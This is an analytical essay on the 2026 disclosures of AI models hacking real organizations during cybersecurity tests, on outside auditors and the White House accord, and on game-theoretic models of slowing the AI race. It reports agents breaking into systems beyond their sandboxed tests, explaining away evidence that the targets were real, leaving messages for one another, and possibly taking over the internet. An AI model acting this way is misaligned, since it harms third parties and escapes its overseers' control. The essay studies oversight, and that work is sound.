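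Hugging Face reported the break-in on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day, saying it was sharing early findings "to help defenders understand what happened" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

Anthropic says that OpenAI's public announcement prompted it to search its own records. It began on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic could reach only two of the organizations at first, and neither had noticed the break-in. This is good evidence that one developer's warning can help another find its own failures.

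More disclosures followed, not all of them from the developers.

| Made public in 2026 | Whose models | How the incident came to light |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | OpenAI traced the break-in that Hugging Face had reported |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement |
| August 4 | Anthropic and OpenAI | A UK government institute reported on its own tests |
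| August 5 | Meta | Meta confirmed an incident and promised a full account |
| September 9 | Anthropic | Anthropic found a fourth case while gathering records for METR |
| Mid-September | Google | A newspaper reported three break-ins, and Google confirmed them |

The government institute was the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. It found that the models had attacked "real people and organizations", according to Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes both Meta's case and Anthropic's to configuration errors.

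Google's models broke into three companies in May, but the public learned of it only after the Wall Street Journal reported it in September. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that a contractor called Irregular ran the test. Irregular had also built the tests in which Claude got out. The fourth Claude incident happened in January. If somebody had noticed it then and Irregular had warned its other customers, Google might have avoided the break-ins in May. A contractor that works for several developers is well placed to pass on warnings, although it may not want to disclose its own mistakes.

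A company that discloses an incident quickly may get part of the explanation wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had apparently believed that the real targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. It said that it should not have made such strong claims in July, and that its early analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

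The Frontier Model Forum warned in May that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports. But the July report still alerted other developers that a supposedly sealed test might be connected to the internet, which was what they most urgently needed to know. An early warning is useful even if the company has to correct its explanation later, because a late one may arrive after the next break-in.

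### Whether disclosure paid

The companies that disclosed the most also attracted much official attention. In August, the Alabama attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about Hugging Face, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. On September 30, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies.

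The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas on October 14, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing material, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the same two companies, possibly that month.

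OpenAI and Anthropic might have fared worse by saying nothing, even though being investigated after disclosing may look like a punishment for honesty. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in when OpenAI came forward, so the truth could have come out anyway. Both companies also had serious incidents to answer for, and an investigation is not yet a penalty. Other developers faced scrutiny too. The US commission's investigation also covers other companies, and a letter about Meta's incident (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations.

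Whether a company saves money by disclosing an incident depends on how likely the incident is to come out anyway. Suppose disclosure would cost the company $50 million, and exposure by somebody else would cost it $200 million. The company can expect to save money by disclosing if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 25 percent. Doubling both costs would not change this threshold. To encourage disclosure, governments have to make it less costly relative to exposure, by treating companies more leniently when they disclose incidents or more harshly when they conceal them.

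OpenAI probably faced a high chance of exposure. Anthropic's disclosure in July is better evidence of willingness to share, because the victims it reached had noticed nothing. Even so, OpenAI's announcement had prompted other people to start looking, and some laws now require developers to report serious incidents. Outside researchers have since made concealment riskier. For example, the research lab Transluce found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

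### Protected reporting in aviation

American aviation has dealt with the fear of punishment by protecting people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

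The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a program for reporting hazards, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, has collected the reports instead. It removes details that could identify people and passes on the safety lessons. Pilots who break a rule by accident and file a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and pilots can't rely on it if the FAA has found them in violation during the previous five years.

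Similar protection could make AI companies more willing to report. In the example above, if protection lowered the cost of disclosure from $50 million to $10 million, a company would save money by coming forward whenever it thought the chance of exposure was above 5 percent. The Frontier Model Forum makes the related argument that companies will limit what they share if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a legal duty to report, and it recommends keeping the two separate. The argument could be right even though the Forum's members would benefit from lighter duties.

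Aviation's reporting system would need changes to work for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but a report about an unreleased frontier model could come from only a few companies. The break-ins of 2026 also harmed outsiders, so they were closer to accidents, which aviation's system does not protect.

Protected reporting seems better suited to early signs of trouble, such as the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May. As in aviation, the person who noticed the problem could report it directly, without waiting for the company to decide whether disclosure was good for business.

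## Outside evaluators and the 2026 White House accord

Protected reporting works only if somebody inside a company decides to speak up. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have continuing access to a developer, close to that of an employee. He made the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that also called for slower AI development. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that OpenAI would follow.

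The evaluators, from organizations such as METR, would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is only partly accurate, because a bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, while a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier developers to admit such evaluators.

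METR already had some access of this kind. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study published that spring, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how the companies used them. Under Amodei's promise, evaluators would be present permanently rather than only for occasional studies.

### What the six companies signed

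On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its four commitments. Each company will have:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
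2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and acknowledged that turning the commitments into law might make sense. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the clause on hacking to the break-ins that several of the companies had disclosed.

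The third commitment resembles Amodei's promise but asks for less.

| | Amodei's promise | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Continuing, close to an employee's | Not specified |
| What outsiders check | Safety practices and promises, incidents, and training | Whether the company's own controls work as intended |
| What they do with a problem | Report incidents | Report to a committee of the company's board |

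The accord fits on one page and is "deliberately light-touch", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Its four commitments don't define an adequate control, require a company to publish what its auditor finds, or give the auditor any power to delay a release. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce them. Microsoft and Amazon both signed the 2023 commitments but are not among the six companies in this accord.

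Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police one another. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake." Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for much the same reason. But INPO shows every chief executive the grades of all the plants, while the accord gives the companies no right to see one another's audits.

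The accord set no dates, but on December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
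| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by December 31. A company that hadn't would stand out among the six and save very little money, so all six will probably hire one without any threat of a penalty. The promise of a board review is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold it by the end of January. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have a month before the board met, so the directors might have no audit to read.

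### The race to the top

Amodei thinks companies often copy a rival's good practice without a law or an agreement requiring it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and explains it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). One company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition pushes the others to match it.

Recruitment is Amodei's main example. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

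In terms of payoffs, suppose it costs a company $20 million a year to admit evaluators. If only one of two companies does so, it attracts staff and customers worth $30 million from the other. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are:

| | B admits evaluators | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A admits evaluators | −20, −20 | 10, −30 |
| A does not | −30, 10 | 0, 0 |

A does better by admitting evaluators whether or not B does. It loses less if B admits them, and gains $10 million by going first if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both companies admit evaluators without needing to trust each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma that works in the public's favor. The companies would each save $20 million by agreeing to keep evaluators out, but either would break that agreement.

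An industry accord could weaken this kind of competition. Once all six companies have an auditor, none can attract recruits by having one. Companies that set a common standard together also share an interest in making it cheap to meet. The accord should help if it brings in companies that recruits and customers would not have persuaded to act, but it could hold back those that would have done more on their own.

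Amodei gives no figures for the effect, and he is describing his own company's strategy. He concedes that commercial pressure to cut corners is "very real", that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Altman's quick response to the promise of embedded evaluators fits the theory. The accord partly fits it too, but the companies had other reasons to accept outside scrutiny, because they had just disclosed a series of break-ins and faced pressure from governments. Amodei doesn't rely on competition alone. The November essay lists embedded evaluators among five things he thinks the law should require.

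A larger weakness is that this kind of competition rewards only what outsiders can see. Recruits can read that a company has hired an auditor, but they can't easily tell how thorough the audit is. If a superficial audit costs $2 million and attracts the same people as a thorough one costing $20 million, a company will do better with the superficial one.

### When silence looks bad

Publishing audit results might help people tell careful companies from careless ones. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, showed why companies might do this voluntarily. They argued that once some sellers reveal how good their products are, buyers will think worse of those that don't.

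Suppose audits give six labs safety scores of 9, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1. Customers don't know the scores, and they value each silent lab at the average for all silent labs. If nobody publishes, that average is 5, so the labs with 9, 8 and 6 gain by publishing. The average for the remaining three is then 2.3, so the lab with 4 publishes. That leaves an average of 1.5, and the lab with 2 publishes too. Only the worst lab has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can now infer its score from its silence.

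The argument that labs will publish without an enforcer depends on several conditions. Labs must be able to keep quiet but not to lie, so the audit has to be honest. They must also lose little by publishing. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and a lab loses the equivalent of 2 points by publishing, labs with scores below 4 will stay silent. A lab with exactly 4 is worth 2 whether it publishes or not, because publishing takes 2 points from its score and the silent labs' scores average 2.

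Outsiders must also know that the lab has a result. If half of all labs have never had an audit, labs with scores below about 4.1 can stay silent and be mistaken for labs that have nothing to report. The accord could prevent this, because from January everybody should know that all six companies have auditors. But the auditors have no deadline, so a company with a bad result could say for a long time that the audit was still under way.

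Finally, people have to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold a number and another had to guess it. Players revealed favorable numbers and withheld worse ones, and many guessers were not skeptical enough about the withheld numbers, at least until they had repeated feedback. Large business customers may learn to ask for an audit report, but ordinary users of a chatbot probably won't.

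### Auditors in Gujarat

Even if companies publish their audits, these are useful only if the auditors tell the truth. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's pollution and reported it to the state's environmental regulator, which could order the plant to close.

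Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. They left 240 under the existing rules and randomly chose 233 for a new system, in which each plant got an auditor at random and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

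Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from a clean report. Auditors gave one to 93 of every 100 plants. If the other seven really were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 with clean reports. That is 56 percent, hardly lower than the 59 percent for all plants.

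Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest people. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants differ from one another), with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

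The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change mattered. Still, it is a serious warning about the accord, under which each company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules. An AI auditor may find it even easier to please the client. Gujarat had a legal limit for smoke, and an engineer could expose a false reading by measuring again. No comparable number defines adequate control of an AI model, so a lenient auditor can give a favorable opinion without falsifying anything.

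Honest auditing also changed how plants in Gujarat behaved, partly because the reports went to a regulator that could punish the plants. Under the accord, the reports go to a committee of the company's own directors.

The six companies could copy much of the new system without a law. They could pay into a common fund that assigned auditors by lot and hired someone else to repeat part of the work. A company with good controls would gain from this, because outsiders would have more reason to believe a favorable report. A company with weak controls would prefer to choose its own auditor, but refusing to join would look bad if most of the others had joined. The companies could arrange this at their regular meetings, though it is not included in the accord or the December dates.

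### METR's work at Anthropic

METR takes no payment from the company it assesses, which avoids the most obvious problem in Gujarat. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from August 12, before Amodei announced the commitment, to October 29. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

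METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

METR's headline estimate is that Anthropic's scores on an index of capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

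METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. As a result, outsiders can't check much of the assessment's reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because publishing methods for faster research would make the race worse. But the same information is commercially valuable, so a company that cared only about profits would also have removed it.

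METR negotiated some protection against misleading redactions. It could say when Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended heavily on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also state its main conclusions about risk.

The missing evidence still matters, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to read it. Without it, other experts can't look for mistakes or offer a better explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says many people have already changed their expectations because of the assessment, and he thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Rivals deciding whether to slow down would also have to trust METR's judgment.

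Trusting an outside evaluator's judgment may still be much better than trusting Anthropic's. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR could read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

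The public statement was not false, but it hid how close the company thought it was to its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after this review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

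An outside evaluator can partly solve the problem of disclosure harming a company, because it can publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets behind it. The reliability of that conclusion depends on the evaluator's independence. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it needs Anthropic's permission for future evaluations, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access may soften its criticism.

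Anthropic has tolerated criticism from METR, which is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic still let METR's staff in three months later. But Anthropic has promoted outside evaluation more than any other company, so its tolerance is poor evidence of how the other signatories would behave.

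The assessment was also small. Two and a half people worked on it for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. By comparison, INPO sends about 20 people to inspect a single nuclear site. METR was answering one question about research speed. Amodei described a larger job, which was to check whether Anthropic keeps all its safety commitments. Even so, bringing in evaluators can help uncover other problems. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while gathering records for METR.

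### Supporters and critics of the accord

The accord's supporters see it as a way to improve safety without waiting for Congress or giving regulators new powers. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, went further, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

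Some signatories were more cautious. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. Amodei also told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with AI's risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*).

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm from AI, because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. He underrates what companies will do voluntarily, since they have good reason to hire auditors and publicize it. But his point about who suffers the consequences does apply to more expensive steps, such as delaying a profitable model. If an auditor recommended a delay, the company would lose revenue while other people would get most of the benefit, and the accord leaves the decision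 to the company.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes a law requiring government testing of the most advanced models before release. Companies and independent assessors would still examine models, but the government would have its own evidence, and a company could not shop around for a more lenient examiner.

But government evaluators need protection from political pressure. The US already has a testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about that independence. The center doesn't depend on fees from AI companies, but it could face pressure from a president who promised, on the day he signed the accord,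 never to "stifle" the technology's growth.

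## Slowing down AI development

Delaying a model costs an AI company much more than hiring an auditor. A slowdown is also the commitment that people most often call a prisoner's dilemma. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2025 RAND report with that label in its title. Whether the label fits depends on how likely the companies think a disaster is, how much of the damage they would bear, and how much they would gain by racing alone.

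### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

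A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. A rival's success is therefore as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1 and as good as the team's own success when *e* is 0.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and *e* is 1. If the leader chose complete safety, the other team could win by lowering its safety to just under 0.7, so the leader would have to lower its safety too. The undercutting stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.3, because the other team could then win only by giving up safety altogether, which would make a disaster certain. The leader wins, but its safety of 0.3 leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

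The paper's most surprising result is that the chance of disaster is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The table shows this chance in four cases, calculated with the paper's formulas. A higher µ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
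| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has more reason to cut corners. The danger falls when teams are less hostile to each other or when skill matters more, and it usually rises with the number of teams.

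This result seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. But the teams in the older model choose only once, so they can't use what they know to punish a rival that breaks a promise. In a longer contest, a lab that knows how capable a rival is can judge how hard it must race, while knowing whether the rival has kept its promise can give the lab a reason to keep its own. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is information about capability, so it could encourage rivals to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

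### How likely a disaster has to be

The two-lab example at the start had no separate term for the risk of disaster. Suppose a lab that races alone has a probability *r* of causing a disaster that lowers its payoff by 20. Its average payoff from racing alone is then 10 − 20*r*. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 8, 8 | 1, 10 − 20*r* |
| A races | 10 − 20*r*, 1 | 4, 4 |

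If B waits, A gets 8 by waiting too and 10 − 20*r* by racing. Waiting is therefore better for A once *r* is above 10 percent, and the game becomes a stag hunt. At 15 percent, racing alone is worth 7, and the game is the same stag hunt as in the earlier example.

A lab should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is at least 3/(1 + 20*r*).

| Probability of disaster (*r*) | How sure a lab must be that its rival will wait |
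|---|---|
| 5% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 75% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 27% |

Putting the risk only on a lab that races alone is artificial, since two racing labs are unlikely to be safer than one. If racing together is also risky, the result depends on who suffers from the disaster. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that ignores safety may lose everything it has gained, while its rivals are unharmed. If each racing lab in the example bears its own risk in this way, racing together is worth 4 − 20*r*. Once *r* is above 15 percent, a lab should wait even if it is certain that its rival will race, so it doesn't need an agreement.

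Suppose instead that a disaster lowers both labs' payoffs by 20 and is equally likely whether one lab races or both do. If B races, A gets 1 − 20*r* by waiting and 4 − 20*r* by racing. A is better off racing however high *r* is, because waiting no longer reduces the risk. The trust thresholds in the table are the same in this version. Even a lab that is terrified of a disaster may therefore race if it expects its rival to. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its commitment to pause.

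The 10 percent threshold also depends on how much of the damage the company bears. If it loses 10 instead of 20 in a disaster, *r* has to exceed 20 percent before racing alone is no longer worthwhile. A company can't lose more than it owns, so harm to the rest of the world may count for little in a purely commercial decision. Legal liability makes the company bear more of that harm, but only up to the value of what it owns.

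Labs may also disagree about *r*. If A thinks *r* is 5 percent, A will race even if B waits. B may think *r* is 20 percent and be willing to wait if there is at least a 60 percent chance that A will wait too. But if B knows what A believes, B will race too. One skeptical lab is therefore enough to prevent a slowdown, even if the other is right about the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. It also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

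Better evidence about *r* could therefore make a slowdown possible without any penalty. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, doing joint research, increasing outside oversight and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. A higher *r* directly affects one of their five factors that help companies cooperate, by reducing what a lab gains from racing when the other does not. If both labs bear the risk when both race, a higher *r* also makes joint racing worse for them.

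### Which game the labs are in

The main argument for calling the race a prisoner's dilemma is the size of the prize. A lab that automates its own research first might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. If the payoff from racing alone were 30 instead of 10, a lab that expected its rival to wait would still race, even if doing so were certain to cause a disaster that lowered its payoff by 20.

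The case for a stag hunt is that a disaster would ruin the companies too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care only about profit, and a disaster ends all their future profits. If a firm's own development at full speed raises its profits by 15 percent a year and its rival's lowers them by 5 percent, the profits of two racing firms grow by 10 percent a year. If safety research advances half as fast as development at full speed, the profits of firms that stay within the safe limit grow by 5 percent a year. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth, which a constant disaster risk of 5 percent a year would cancel out.

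With these figures, and assuming that each firm can see the other's progress at once, there are three possibilities:

- Below a risk of 5 percent a year, the firms cannot keep to the safe pace, and both prefer racing.
- From 5 to 7.5 percent, racing and the safe pace are both equilibria.
- Above 7.5 percent, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

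The figures are invented, but they show that companies don't have to be altruistic to slow down. Faster safety research and greater patience both make the safe pace easier to sustain.

Racing may also increase the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing leaves researchers less time to study AI systems at each level of capability. Fierce competition gives companies a reason to move people and AI systems from safety research to improving capabilities. A company that treats *r* as fixed when it decides to race will therefore underestimate the risk.

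*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how people behaved in a laboratory race. Players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which suggests that one side's restraint can encourage the other's. But players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, so the companies with the weakest models may be the hardest to bring into a slowdown.

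Some people think there is no dilemma to solve because no slowdown is needed. If extra time made AI no safer, waiting together might be worth only 3 to each lab, compared with 4 for racing together. Both labs would race, and neither would want an agreement to stop. In September 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Amodei now wants to slow down, but he thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world, so he thinks researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of more capable ones.

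The break-ins of 2026 weaken this argument, because they gave researchers real failures to study and security problems to fix, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is. Other critics, whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, warn that government intervention could protect the profits of established AI companies. These critics may be right even if the danger is serious, because a slowdown could make the world safer and also make it harder for new companies to compete.

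### The calls to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could work together in ways nobody intended. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

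His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in order. First, companies admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support for slowing down, according to Fudenberg and Koh. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on the tools that a slowdown would need. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a staff meeting where Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped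 accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

These statements, like the companies' conditional promises, are weak evidence of which game the companies are in, because a company gains from its rival's restraint in either one. There is stronger evidence in what a company gives up before its rivals have agreed to anything.

### The waiting period

In November, Amodei proposed a more specific limit. After a company trains a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, the law would bar the company from using that model to improve future frontier models, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could make the wait much longer. The company could still use older models for this research. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their successors faster than people can understand and control them.

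Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. It will not use a new frontier model for research on improving capabilities during the first 14 days after training.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much these waits would slow progress. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. The table gives their central estimates, which assume the waiting period stays in force as AI takes over more of the research.

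| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | Not estimated separately | Not estimated separately | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | Not estimated |

The total delay can exceed the waiting period because companies have to wait again after each new model. But it is shorter than the sum of all the waits, since research continues during each wait with the best older model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland says the uncertainty is high.

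Even the 60-day wait would cause much less delay than the year or two that Amodei wants. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require waiting almost six months after each new model. The required wait could be longer, because the estimated delay per day of waiting is smaller for the 60-day period than for the 14-day one.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Lifland is more positive, partly because the experiment lets a company practice this kind of limit. But a short wait is easier to accept, so Anthropic's willingness to wait 14 days doesn't show that it would wait six months while its rivals carried on.

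### Delays that companies made alone

OpenAI and Anthropic announced several larger delays in 2026, none of which depended on a rival doing the same.

| Announced | Company | Delay | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused one stage of training for two weeks and kept its largest run of that kind on hold | Security, monitoring and alignment had to keep up with more capable models |
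| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training of its latest models until it had more safeguards | Agents had acted in unexpected ways on government websites |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had become more persistent but fell short of the company's safety standard |
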